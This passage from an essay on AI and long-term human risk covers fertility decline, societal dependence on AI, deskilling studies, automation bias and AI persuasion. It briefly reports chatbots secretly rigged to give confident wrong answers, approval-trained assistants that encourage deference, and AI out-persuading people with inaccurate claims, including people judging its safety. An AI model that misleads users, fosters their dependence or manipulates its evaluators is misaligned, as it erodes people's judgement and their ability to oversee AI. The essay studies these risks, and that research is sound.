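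Geruso and Spears see little chance that this decline would continue "until the last couple has only one child". They worry that a later disaster could more easily wipe out a population that had shrunk to a few million, or a few hundred million. But even a few million is about a thousand times as many people as Vermeer thought enough to revive the species, so the disaster would still have to be enormous.

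Over 640 years, tastes, religions and laws could also change, and medicine could let people have children much later in life. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) includes scenarios in which fertility recovers and others in which it stays low. A recovery to 2.1 children per woman would stop the decline but not reverse it. In the simple arithmetic above, a world that had 1.5 children per woman for 300 years and then returned to 2.1 would settle at about 280 million people.

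The decline might even end the abundance that caused it. Geruso and Spears argue that a smaller population supports fewer specialists, produces fewer new ideas and has fewer people to share fixed costs. They doubt, for example, that a much smaller economy would still develop new vaccines. If the machines needed human engineers, a shrinking population would lose its comforts long before it died out, and comfort could then no longer keep people from having children. Abundance could last until extinction only if the machines could run without people.

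### World fertility and the depopulation debate

World fertility is now close to replacement level. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates it at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, and gives an 80 per cent chance that the world's population will peak this century. A decade earlier, the United Nations put that chance at about 30 per cent.

*Terra Incognita* (Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) concludes that global fertility is likely to be below replacement for the first time ever. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports the two economists' figures. They adjusted the UN's estimate for recent birth registrations and got a rate of at most 2.19 children per woman. They put global replacement at about 2.20, because death rates and sex ratios differ between countries, and they acknowledge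 that the gap is within the margin of error. If current trends continue, they expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056. The UN's central projection is a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084.

Such estimates can quickly go out of date. For the Philippines, the UN's population agency gives a fertility rate of 1.9 for 2026, but a national survey had already found 1.7 in 2025, according to *UN agency* (2026). The same survey series found 2.7 in 2017.

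Spears and Geruso brought the subject to a wide audience with their book *After the Spike* (2025). The title refers to the spike in a graph of births over thousands of years, which rises steeply to the present and, if fertility stays low, falls just as steeply. Spears told Texas Standard that depopulation is the likely future, with each generation smaller than the one before. Their best evidence is that low fertility has not reversed. In 27 countries with reliable records, the average number of children women had over their lives fell below 1.9 for some generation born in 1950 or later, and it has not climbed back above 2 in any of them. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), Geruso and Spears add that government incentives can change the number of births in a particular year without much changing how many children women have in the end.

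This is strong evidence about the next few decades but much weaker evidence about the next six centuries, because those 27 countries have had low fertility for only a few generations at most and share a great deal of culture and technology. *With a Whimper* cites a statistical forecast that gives a 90 per cent chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a reversal before then. Population Matters' *After the Spike* (2025) points out that the longer projections describe what would happen if fertility stayed low, and the UN's own projections stop at 2100.

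Most of this debate is about prosperity rather than survival. Writing for another campaign group in *Experts*, Nater (2026) reports that the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz think low fertility could bring economic benefits. They could be right about that even if fertility never recovered, since an economy can do well for a century while its population shrinks.

### Does comfort explain the fall in births?

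Over the long run, people have had fewer children as they have grown richer. Geruso and Spears note that a family today could live as a family did in 1990, with as many children as was usual then, and still have money left over. Kearney and Levine's research paper, *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, finds that short-term changes in income or prices cannot account for the decline. In *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, Kearney and Levine (2026) think that people's priorities have shifted as options for meaningful lives without children have grown. This is about as close as researchers come to saying that people stop having children because they would rather do other things.

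However, the recent fall in fertility has been steepest in poorer places. According to Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, it is mostly happening in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. Thailand's fertility rate was 0.87 in 2025, Colombia's 1.01 and Iran's 1.35. They expect richer and better-educated people to have more children than their poorer compatriots in the future. If comfort were the main cause, we would expect the opposite pattern.

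Their own explanation, which they say is a conjecture, is what they call modernity. Long education, demanding careers and high expectations of parents make a third child harder to raise, while people who have no children lose little by it, economically or socially. An economy run by AI might make childlessness even more comfortable, as the abundance argument supposes, but it might also remove some of the burden of having children. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests another cause, the slow spread of birth control that people can get and use, which has little to do with either comfort or burden.

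AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers, could lower births by making it easier to live without a partner. Experiments so far have tested only the first part of this idea, how chatbots affect loneliness and social life. In 2025 researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and spent less time with other people. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person did. People who feel less lonely might look for a partner with more confidence, or they might stop looking.

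Neither study followed people long enough to count partnerships or births, so neither shows that companions reduce births. Companions also can't have started the decline. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the part of fertility that moves in step across countries peaked in 1978, more than forty years before modern chatbots existed. Like companions, smartphones replace time spent with other people, and the two economists think smartphones have sped up the fall more than they have caused it. Companions might do the same. To find out, researchers would have to follow users and similar non-users for many years. They would also have to account for the fact that people who take up a companion were probably already less likely to have children.

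### Universe 25

People who argue that comfort is deadly often cite an experiment with mice. In 1968 the American researcher John B. Calhoun put four pairs into a square metal enclosure about two and a half metres across, which he called Universe 25. He supplied unlimited food, water and nesting material and kept out predators and, as far as he could, disease. The colony stopped growing after about a year and a half, when it had reached 2,200 mice. Mothers abandoned or attacked their young. Some males, whom Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", didn't fight or court and did little but eat, sleep and groom themselves. No mouse born after day 600 survived. When Calhoun published his account in 1973, only ageing mice remained and he expected the colony to die out.

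Calhoun's mice had plenty of food but no way out of their enclosure, so the experiment can't show that abundance made them die out. In the wild, young mice that find no place in a group move away or die. In the enclosure they stayed, and more and more animals competed for the same few social positions. Calhoun blamed this crowding for the breakdown. To test whether abundance was the cause, he would have needed a second colony with as much food but also room to leave. He reported that mice moved to uncrowded enclosures late in the experiment still failed to breed normally, but those mice had grown up in the crowd.

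The mice also died out in a different way from the one demographers describe. They kept conceiving for most of a year after day 600, but their young died. In low-fertility countries, nearly all children survive, and people have few children largely because they use contraception. A wealthy, shrinking population would also have more and more space per person.

### Groups that keep having children

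The strongest objection to extinction through low births is natural selection. If some families or communities have many children, and those children grow up to have many of their own, their share of the population will gradually grow until average fertility rises again. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) models this effect. According to the summary in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, if about 30 per cent of the variation in fertility is inherited, world fertility begins to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without inheritance.

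The reply is that children also copy people who are not their parents. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, set out the condition in its simplest form. Let F be the number of daughters that an average woman in a high-fertility group has, and p the share of those daughters who keep the group's habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1.

Geruso and Spears say that high fertility used to mean about six children per woman, now means about 2.5, and may soon mean 1.8. With a replacement level of 2.1 children per woman, a group averaging six needs to keep only 35 per cent of its children to avoid shrinking. A group averaging 2.5 must keep 84 per cent, and one averaging 1.8 shrinks even if nobody leaves.

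Arenberg and colleagues give evidence that culture has been moving in this direction. They compared the number of children women had by the age of 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for 60 per cent of the world's births. Fertility had fallen in all but two of the countries, and in all 16 groups in India, divided by region, religion, education and whether people lived in towns. In the United States, women who attend religious services have more children than those who don't, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about a fifth fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

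They also object that the model in Collins and Page leaves out changes in how many children people want. It makes each generation's fertility depend only on the previous generation's, so it predicts rising fertility in rich countries, where fertility fell for decades. One of the model's two authors, replying on Overcoming Bias, agreed that it was fair to ask whether fertility would get back above replacement, and called for more research on how culture and inheritance interact.

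Culture has outpaced selection so far, and it is reasonable to expect the world population to shrink. The same evidence gives much less reason to expect extinction, because every community would have to fall below replacement and stay there. Arenberg and colleagues illustrate their argument with a world in which high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80 per cent of whom stay in the high-fertility group. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. Once the mix of the two groups has settled, the population shrinks by only about 1.3 per cent per generation. At that pace, 8.2 billion people would take more than 30,000 years to become 1,000. If 84 per cent of the high-fertility women's daughters stayed instead of 80, the population would grow.

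A single community with a high birth rate could be enough to prevent extinction. Suppose that the rest of the world has one child per woman, while one isolated community of 100,000 people grows by half in each generation. It could do so if women had four children each and about a fifth of the children left. After 21 generations, the community would have about 500 million members, and everyone else would number little more than a thousand. The community would have to keep its customs for six centuries, which few have done, and AI might by then influence which customs spread. Geruso and Spears doubt that a group could hold together in this way once it had hundreds of millions of members. But a group that large could lose most of its discipline and still be far from dying out.

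### Could AI make children easier to raise?

AI could also raise birth rates. If parents have fewer children than they want because childcare is exhausting and hard to combine with a career, then machines that cook, clean, tutor and sit up with a crying baby would remove part of the reason. Geruso and Spears say an optimist might hope for artificial wombs and robotic nannies, though they wouldn't count on having them within 300 years. They also think the unequal division of childcare between men and women lowers birth rates, and machines could take over some of the work that fathers have left to mothers.

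Past experience suggests that spending more on families may do little to raise birth rates. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland each spend about twice the share of national income on family benefits that the United States does. Yet in 2019 the fertility rate was 1.70 children per woman in Sweden, Denmark and the United States, 1.53 in Norway and 1.35 in Finland.

But wealth from AI might affect birth rates differently from wealth in the past. As wages rose, parents who stayed at home gave up more income, which made children more costly. If machines did most paid work and people still received a good income, parents would give up very little income by spending the day with their children. No country has tried this. It would help people who want more children than they have, but not people who would rather do something else, a group that Kearney and Levine think is growing. Fernandez-Villaverde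 and Norrick expect very low fertility to continue, but they name AI as one of two things that could change their forecast, and they don't predict in which direction.

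## Could people become unable to live without AI?

If AI ran the systems that supply food, water and power, and no people knew how to run them, people might have only weeks to change course after those systems stopped, whereas falling births would give them centuries. Kaczynski expected people to become so dependent on machines that switching them off would be suicide, but he gave no way to tell when a society had reached that point.

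### How a useful system becomes indispensable

Suppose a company that runs an electricity grid lets an AI system take over a job its engineers used to do, such as deciding minute by minute which power stations should produce more. The AI does the job better, so the engineers stop practising. After a few years the company closes its training course, because nobody does the job any more. Then it scraps the old control desks, which cost money to maintain. By now the company can't switch the AI off without blacking out its customers, so it keeps the AI running even if its managers have begun to doubt it.

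Each of these decisions is sensible when the company makes it. Grey and Segerie likewise describe enfeeblement as the sum of many small, reasonable choices to hand tasks to AI. Every choice makes it slightly harder to act without AI, which makes the next choice easier. They warn that beyond certain thresholds, which they don't specify, people might find it practically impossible to go back, even if they could see the danger.

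People will also put up with more harm from a system they depend on. Suppose an AI system that runs a country's farms starts wasting a tenth of their water. People would probably switch it off if that meant one poor harvest, but if it meant famine, they would put up with the waste, and perhaps with much worse.

An organisation can become unable to do without an AI system that it still has the formal power to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it may have the legal authority to stop the system, and physical access to it, but no workable alternative. They therefore ask whether people could take a task back in practice, not whether they have the right to. They also note that an off switch helps only if people notice the problem in time and can find the parts responsible. Stopping one program may not stop a process that runs through several companies, some of which have already acted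 on the program's output.

### When is it too late?

Let R be the time people would need to restore human operation, and S the time for which stocks of food, fuel and medicine would last without the machines. A society cannot safely lose its AI when

R > S.

An invented example shows how a country could get there without noticing. Its grid needs 200 operators who can run it by hand, and it has 1,000. It trains no more, and each year a tenth of those who remain retire or leave. After n years it has

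1,000 × 0.9ⁿ

operators. This falls below 200 when n is ln(5) ÷ ln(1/0.9), or about 15.3. So the country has too few operators after a little over 15 years. The lights stay on, because the AI is still running the grid, and nobody finds out until something forces the operators to take over.

To estimate how long the country would need to recover, suppose a training course takes 18 months, each remaining operator can teach two trainees at a time, and experienced operators keep leaving at the same rate.

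| Years since training stopped | Operators left | Time needed to have 200 again |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | None |
| 15 | 206 | None |
| 20 | 122 | 18 months |
| 30 | 42 | 3 years |
| 40 | 15 | 4½ years |

If the country's stocks last three months, R exceeds S as soon as the number of operators drops below 200. If they last two years, the country has about ten more years before R exceeds S, because until then one course would produce enough new operators. Larger stocks only delay the problem as long as nobody is training.

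The shortage might begin earlier, because operators who haven't run a grid by hand for years may no longer be able to. If only half of the remaining operators could still do the job, the country would have too few after about nine years. It would also need working equipment, and building new control desks might take longer than training new operators.

In practice, the threshold would be less sharp. With 185 operators instead of 200, the country could probably keep most of the grid running and ration the electricity. It could also borrow operators from abroad, unless its neighbours had closed their courses too.

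The example assumes a sudden loss of AI, which is its most important limit. If people decide to stop using a system that still works, they can leave it running while they train their replacements. They could spend three years on this without using up any stocks, and the AI could do some of the teaching. So dependence traps people mainly when the AI fails without warning or when they urgently need to stop it. At other times the obstacle is cost, because a company that pays for hundreds of operators it doesn't currently need will have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't.

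Organisations have lost skills for reasons unrelated to AI. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had left, according to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Officials spent $69 million on the problem before they could produce it again. In the 2000s the US Navy also stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars. It later resumed the lessons because it worried about attacks on satellite navigation. Recovering this skill was easier because plenty of people still knew how to teach it. In both cases the rest of society was working normally and could wait for the skill to be recovered.

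### Do experts lose skills they stop using?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied what happened when doctors who had got used to the software worked without it.

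Four Polish clinics introduced the AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months after. The doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

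The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes. Zhou (2025), in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

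*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is proportionally as large as the fall in the main measure. It was not statistically significant because the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not change, which is better evidence that the doctors could still do the job.

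Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something after 28 years. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that doctors who use AI constantly can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor whose attention has slipped could probably recover much faster than one who had forgotten what an adenoma looks like, so R would be short.

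Later studies have not found the same effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas became better, and the others stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

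In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested for deskilling more directly by having thirteen Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which are easier to record than adenomas because nobody has to examine them under a microscope. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

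| Study | Doctors | Colonoscopies | Comparison | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 | 1,443 | Three months before and after AI arrived | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 | 4,712 | Three years, with AI in half the rooms | Did not decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 | 5,013 | Before, during and after a period with AI | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

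The Norwegian study found no clear effect, but it was large enough to be informative. For its experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish study estimated a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The studies used different measures, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in Norway.

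The experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills, though, because the software did not help them find more polyps, and people may not come to rely on a tool that does little for them. None of the three studies tested what happens when people stop practising for years. In Poland and at Okumura's centre, doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, and in Norway the experienced doctors used it for only some months. We can therefore learn little from these studies about a grid operator who last did the job by hand fifteen years ago.

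### Do beginners still learn?

In the grid example, the country runs out of operators mainly because it stops training new ones. AI could have a similar effect even while courses stay open, if students use it to do the exercises that would have taught them the skill.

A field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, tested how practising with AI affects students' later performance without it. Almost a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version set up as a tutor, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the no-AI group on the practice problems, but 17 per cent lower than that group on a later exam taken without AI. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) says this version largely avoided the harm.

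Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a smaller trial at Anthropic, which they reported in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI users had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because people who took over from a failed machine would need that skill first. The AI users who did well on the quiz were mainly those who had asked the assistant to explain things.

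Several other experiments suggest the same thing. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people solved fraction problems, 308 of them with AI at first. AI improved their results, but once the researchers took it away, this group solved fewer problems than the people who had never had it. This repeated the result of the team's first experiment, after the researchers had corrected for a difference in ability between the two groups.

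In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask a simulated AI for help at a price. They asked more often when the price was lower, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. The help may not have caused the worse performance, because people who were bad at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask.

Not every study finds harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues, in which AI help improved people's results and the researchers detected no change in skill afterwards. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors in Kraków, reports that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But trainees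 still have to look at an adenoma when software points it out, whereas a chatbot that solves an equation leaves the student with nothing to do.

These experiments are good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does the thinking for them, at least over an hour or a few weeks. They don't show that a whole profession would disappear. A country that wanted to keep 200 grid operators could train them without AI, or with an AI that only gave hints. But it would have little reason to pay for that training while the AI was working well.

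### The comparison with electricity and fertiliser

People already depend on technologies they could not give up. In 2008 the environmental scientist Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser fed about 48 per cent of the world's population. If every fertiliser plant closed for good, billions of people might starve. A long worldwide loss of electricity could be just as deadly. Yet people have relied on both technologies for over a century, and the population has grown several times over, which suggests that dependence alone is not enough to endanger the species.

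Today, engineers in many countries know how to make ammonia, the starting point for most nitrogen fertiliser. When one plant breaks down, people repair it while the others keep running. If AI systems took over both the repairs and the training of new engineers, one failure could stop a service and leave no one able to restore it.

This reply is sound, but it applies only if AI takes over the maintenance as well as the work. If human engineers can still repair or replace the AI that a power grid uses, the grid is in much the same position as a farm that uses fertiliser. Even a society without engineers might recover if a second AI system, from a different maker, could do the repairs when the first one failed.

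Dependence on fertiliser is in one way more worrying than dependence on AI, because no older method of farming could feed eight billion people, whereas people ran electricity grids for about a century without modern AI and left manuals behind. But a future grid might balance hundreds of millions of batteries, cars and solar panels, adjusting each one every second, and human operators could not take that over, however many a country had kept. To do without AI, people would have to build a simpler grid, which could take decades. AI could also make farming or medicine too complicated for people to manage.

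### How dependence could lead to deaths

Dependence on AI reduces a society's recovery capacity, meaning the people, skills, stocks and institutions that allow it to survive a disaster and rebuild. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, dependence lowers Q, the chance of avoiding a permanent ending after a catastrophe. It doesn't kill anyone while the machines are working. A country with no grid operators and a perfectly reliable AI would have electricity indefinitely. People would die only if something else happened, such as a failure of the AI, a war, an epidemic or a solar storm that damaged the grid. But dependence can also turn a fault that engineers would once have fixed in a day into a catastrophe.

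If AI stopped working, dependence on it would have to be almost total for the shutdown to kill everyone. Even if only one person in 100,000 could live without AI, about 82,000 would survive, well above the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 5,000 for extinction. They would have a harder time than the survivors of past disasters, because nobody elsewhere could send grain or doctors if their harvest failed. To kill them all, a second disaster would have to reach every community before they had recovered from the first.

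Dependence could be more dangerous if the machines kept running than if they stopped. An automated economy could go on feeding most people while taking land and water even from the last communities that lived without it. The people who depended on it might see the damage and still be unable to switch it off, because they would starve within months. The communities that could survive a shutdown would have no power to order one.

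Dependence on AI would end in extinction only if the system also stopped feeding the people who relied on it or made the planet unfit for them to live on. They would then have nothing to lose by switching it off, but by that time they might no longer know how to grow their own food. Dependence explains why they would have waited so long, but what the economy rewarded or what the system's owners wanted would have to explain why it turned land and water to other uses.

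## What if people stop trusting their own judgement?

A grid operator who still knows how to run the grid by hand might leave the AI in charge because she no longer trusts her own reading of the dials when it differs from the AI's. Or she might be sure the AI is wrong but not overrule it, because her employer disciplines operators who do. Training more operators wouldn't solve either problem.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgement. They give the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation. She still knows where she is and can still go where she likes.

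### When a human check makes things worse

Kaczynski expected people to hand decisions to machines because the machines' decisions would bring better results. A calculation shows why each choice to do so can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor reviews an AI system's yes-or-no diagnoses. She is right 90 per cent of the time, her mistakes have nothing to do with the system's, and her answer stands whenever they disagree. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients.

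| | System that is right 70% of the time | System that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses by the system | 300 | 10 |
| Wrong diagnoses the doctor corrects | 270 | 9 |
| Right diagnoses the doctor overturns | 70 | 99 |
| Wrong diagnoses in the end | 100 | 100 |

Because her answer always overrides the system's, the final result is exactly as accurate as she is. That is much better than the weaker system would do alone, but it means ten times as many errors as the better system would make alone. She disagrees with the better system 108 times and is right in only nine of those cases. If she knows this, she should defer to it, and a hospital that cares about its patients should tell her to.

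But if she always defers to the machine, the hospital loses useful information. Nine of the better system's ten mistakes are among those 108 disagreements. If the hospital ran a further test after each disagreement, and the test was always right, only one patient in 1,000 would get a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who is less accurate than the machine can therefore still make diagnosis safer, as long as she forms her own opinion and someone investigates the disagreements. But 99 of the 108 tests would only confirm that the machine was right, so the hospital might stop paying for them, and the doctor might get tired of being wrong and stop objecting.

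### Shared errors and questions without an answer key

An accuracy of 99 per cent could mean scattered mistakes or the same mistake repeated. If ten patients in 1,000 get wrong diagnoses for unrelated reasons, other doctors will probably notice some of the errors. But if every hospital uses the same system and it misreads one new disease, they will all make the same mistake, and no hospital's results will look odd beside the others'. This is a common-cause failure in which the backup, human judgement, also fails. A second AI system may not help much if it learned from the same data.

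Each doctor who defers to the machine is doing the best she can for her own patient. Her independent opinion would mainly protect other doctors' patients, by making a shared error easier to spot, and nobody rewards her for that. So everyone can have a good reason to defer, even if that leaves nobody to notice when the machine is wrong.

Deferring to an AI is harder to justify when people are deciding what they want. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could misinform her about the forest. It could also talk her into putting jobs before wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view. A more knowledgeable assistant would be less likely to get the facts about the forest wrong, but that would not make it an authority on what she should care about.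 If moral questions have right answers, a machine might know those better too, but there is no list of agreed answers to check it against, as there is for old diagnoses.

### Do people overrule a machine that is wrong?

Psychologists began to study automation bias in the 1990s, mostly in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. The students with the aid missed events that it didn't flag, and followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were always correct, showed otherwise. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

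Chatbots can give advice about almost anything, and they explain their answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) say people show "cognitive surrender" when they adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with using a calculator, where people leave the arithmetic to the machine but still decide what to calculate. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced what students remembered, and it uses the same contrast to explain why calculators and search engines did not.

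Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles that invite a wrong first answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven of these puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

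People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and accepted its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

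The 80 per cent figure exaggerates how often people gave up their own judgement, because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. A better measure is the drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, which means wrong advice led people to fail nearly a third of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

Trusting the chatbot wasn't foolish either. Nobody had told the participants that the researchers had tampered with it, and Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. In another experiment, they paid some people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These people rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, while people who got neither payment nor feedback rejected 20 per cent. But even the paid group solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent of those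 they did without it.

So people become more independent when mistakes have consequences for them and they find out quickly. Neither condition would help with a rare shared error whose effects take years to appear. Making chatbots seem less like people might also help, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test this.

AI advice also makes people less likely to admit that they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). A doctor who gets a confident answer from an AI may skip a test that she would have ordered if she had admitted she was unsure.

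### What people let a chatbot decide

We can learn little from laboratory puzzles about what people hand over to AI in their own lives. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest for signs that users might come to believe false things, leave moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make choices for them that should have reflected their own values. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations.

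Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people had 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, that rate would still mean 76,000 such cases a day. When the researchers included moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 per cent for software development. Some users asked Claude what to do before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first.

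These rates describe conversations that could have led to harm, and signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they had done something that did not fit their values. For example, some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never go back and say so.

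Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trained a chatbot to win approval might therefore teach it to encourage deference, much as the email assistant in Critch and Russell's story learned to make people nervous. But Anthropic's training may not have this effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers.

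The problem may be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. One possible reason is that as chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people bother to rate ordinary conversations, so troubling ones make up more of the sample.

Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had already argued in print that AI could gradually disempower people. The data came from Anthropic and its models did the rating, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. In a test, the model's rating was within one step of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four steps. The researchers have published their instructions to the model, so other companies could repeat the study on their own chatbots.

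The study shows that some people defer to AI on matters they should know best, such as whether to end a relationship. It provides much less evidence about whether a government or a group of engineers would do the same. Someone who lets a chatbot write her break-up message might still object to an obvious problem, such as brown tap water.

### AI that out-argues experts

People can also change their minds because AI argues well, without losing confidence in themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political proposal on a 100-point scale before and after talking about it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world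 champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the last experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so AI's reputation for being right can't explain much of this. AI seems to have won by saying more, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. That is worrying for anyone who has to judge whether an AI system is safe by discussing the question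 with it.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months later, AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. So one conversation with a stranger has little lasting effect. Nobody has yet tested whether years of daily conversation would have a larger one.

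### Chess, distrust and good advice

Chess players kept their confidence after machines surpassed them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the game has become more popular since. People can also learn from a machine that is better than they are. Top chess players now use programs to prepare, and in 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that professional players of Go, another board game, made better moves after AI had beaten the world's best players.

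But tournaments forbid players to consult a computer during a game, so they have to keep using their own judgement. A company has no such rule and will usually prefer whatever gets the best results. Chess players also agree on the goal and find out within hours whether they have reached it. And people don't always learn from a better machine. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters made more factual claims but weren't measurably more persuasive.

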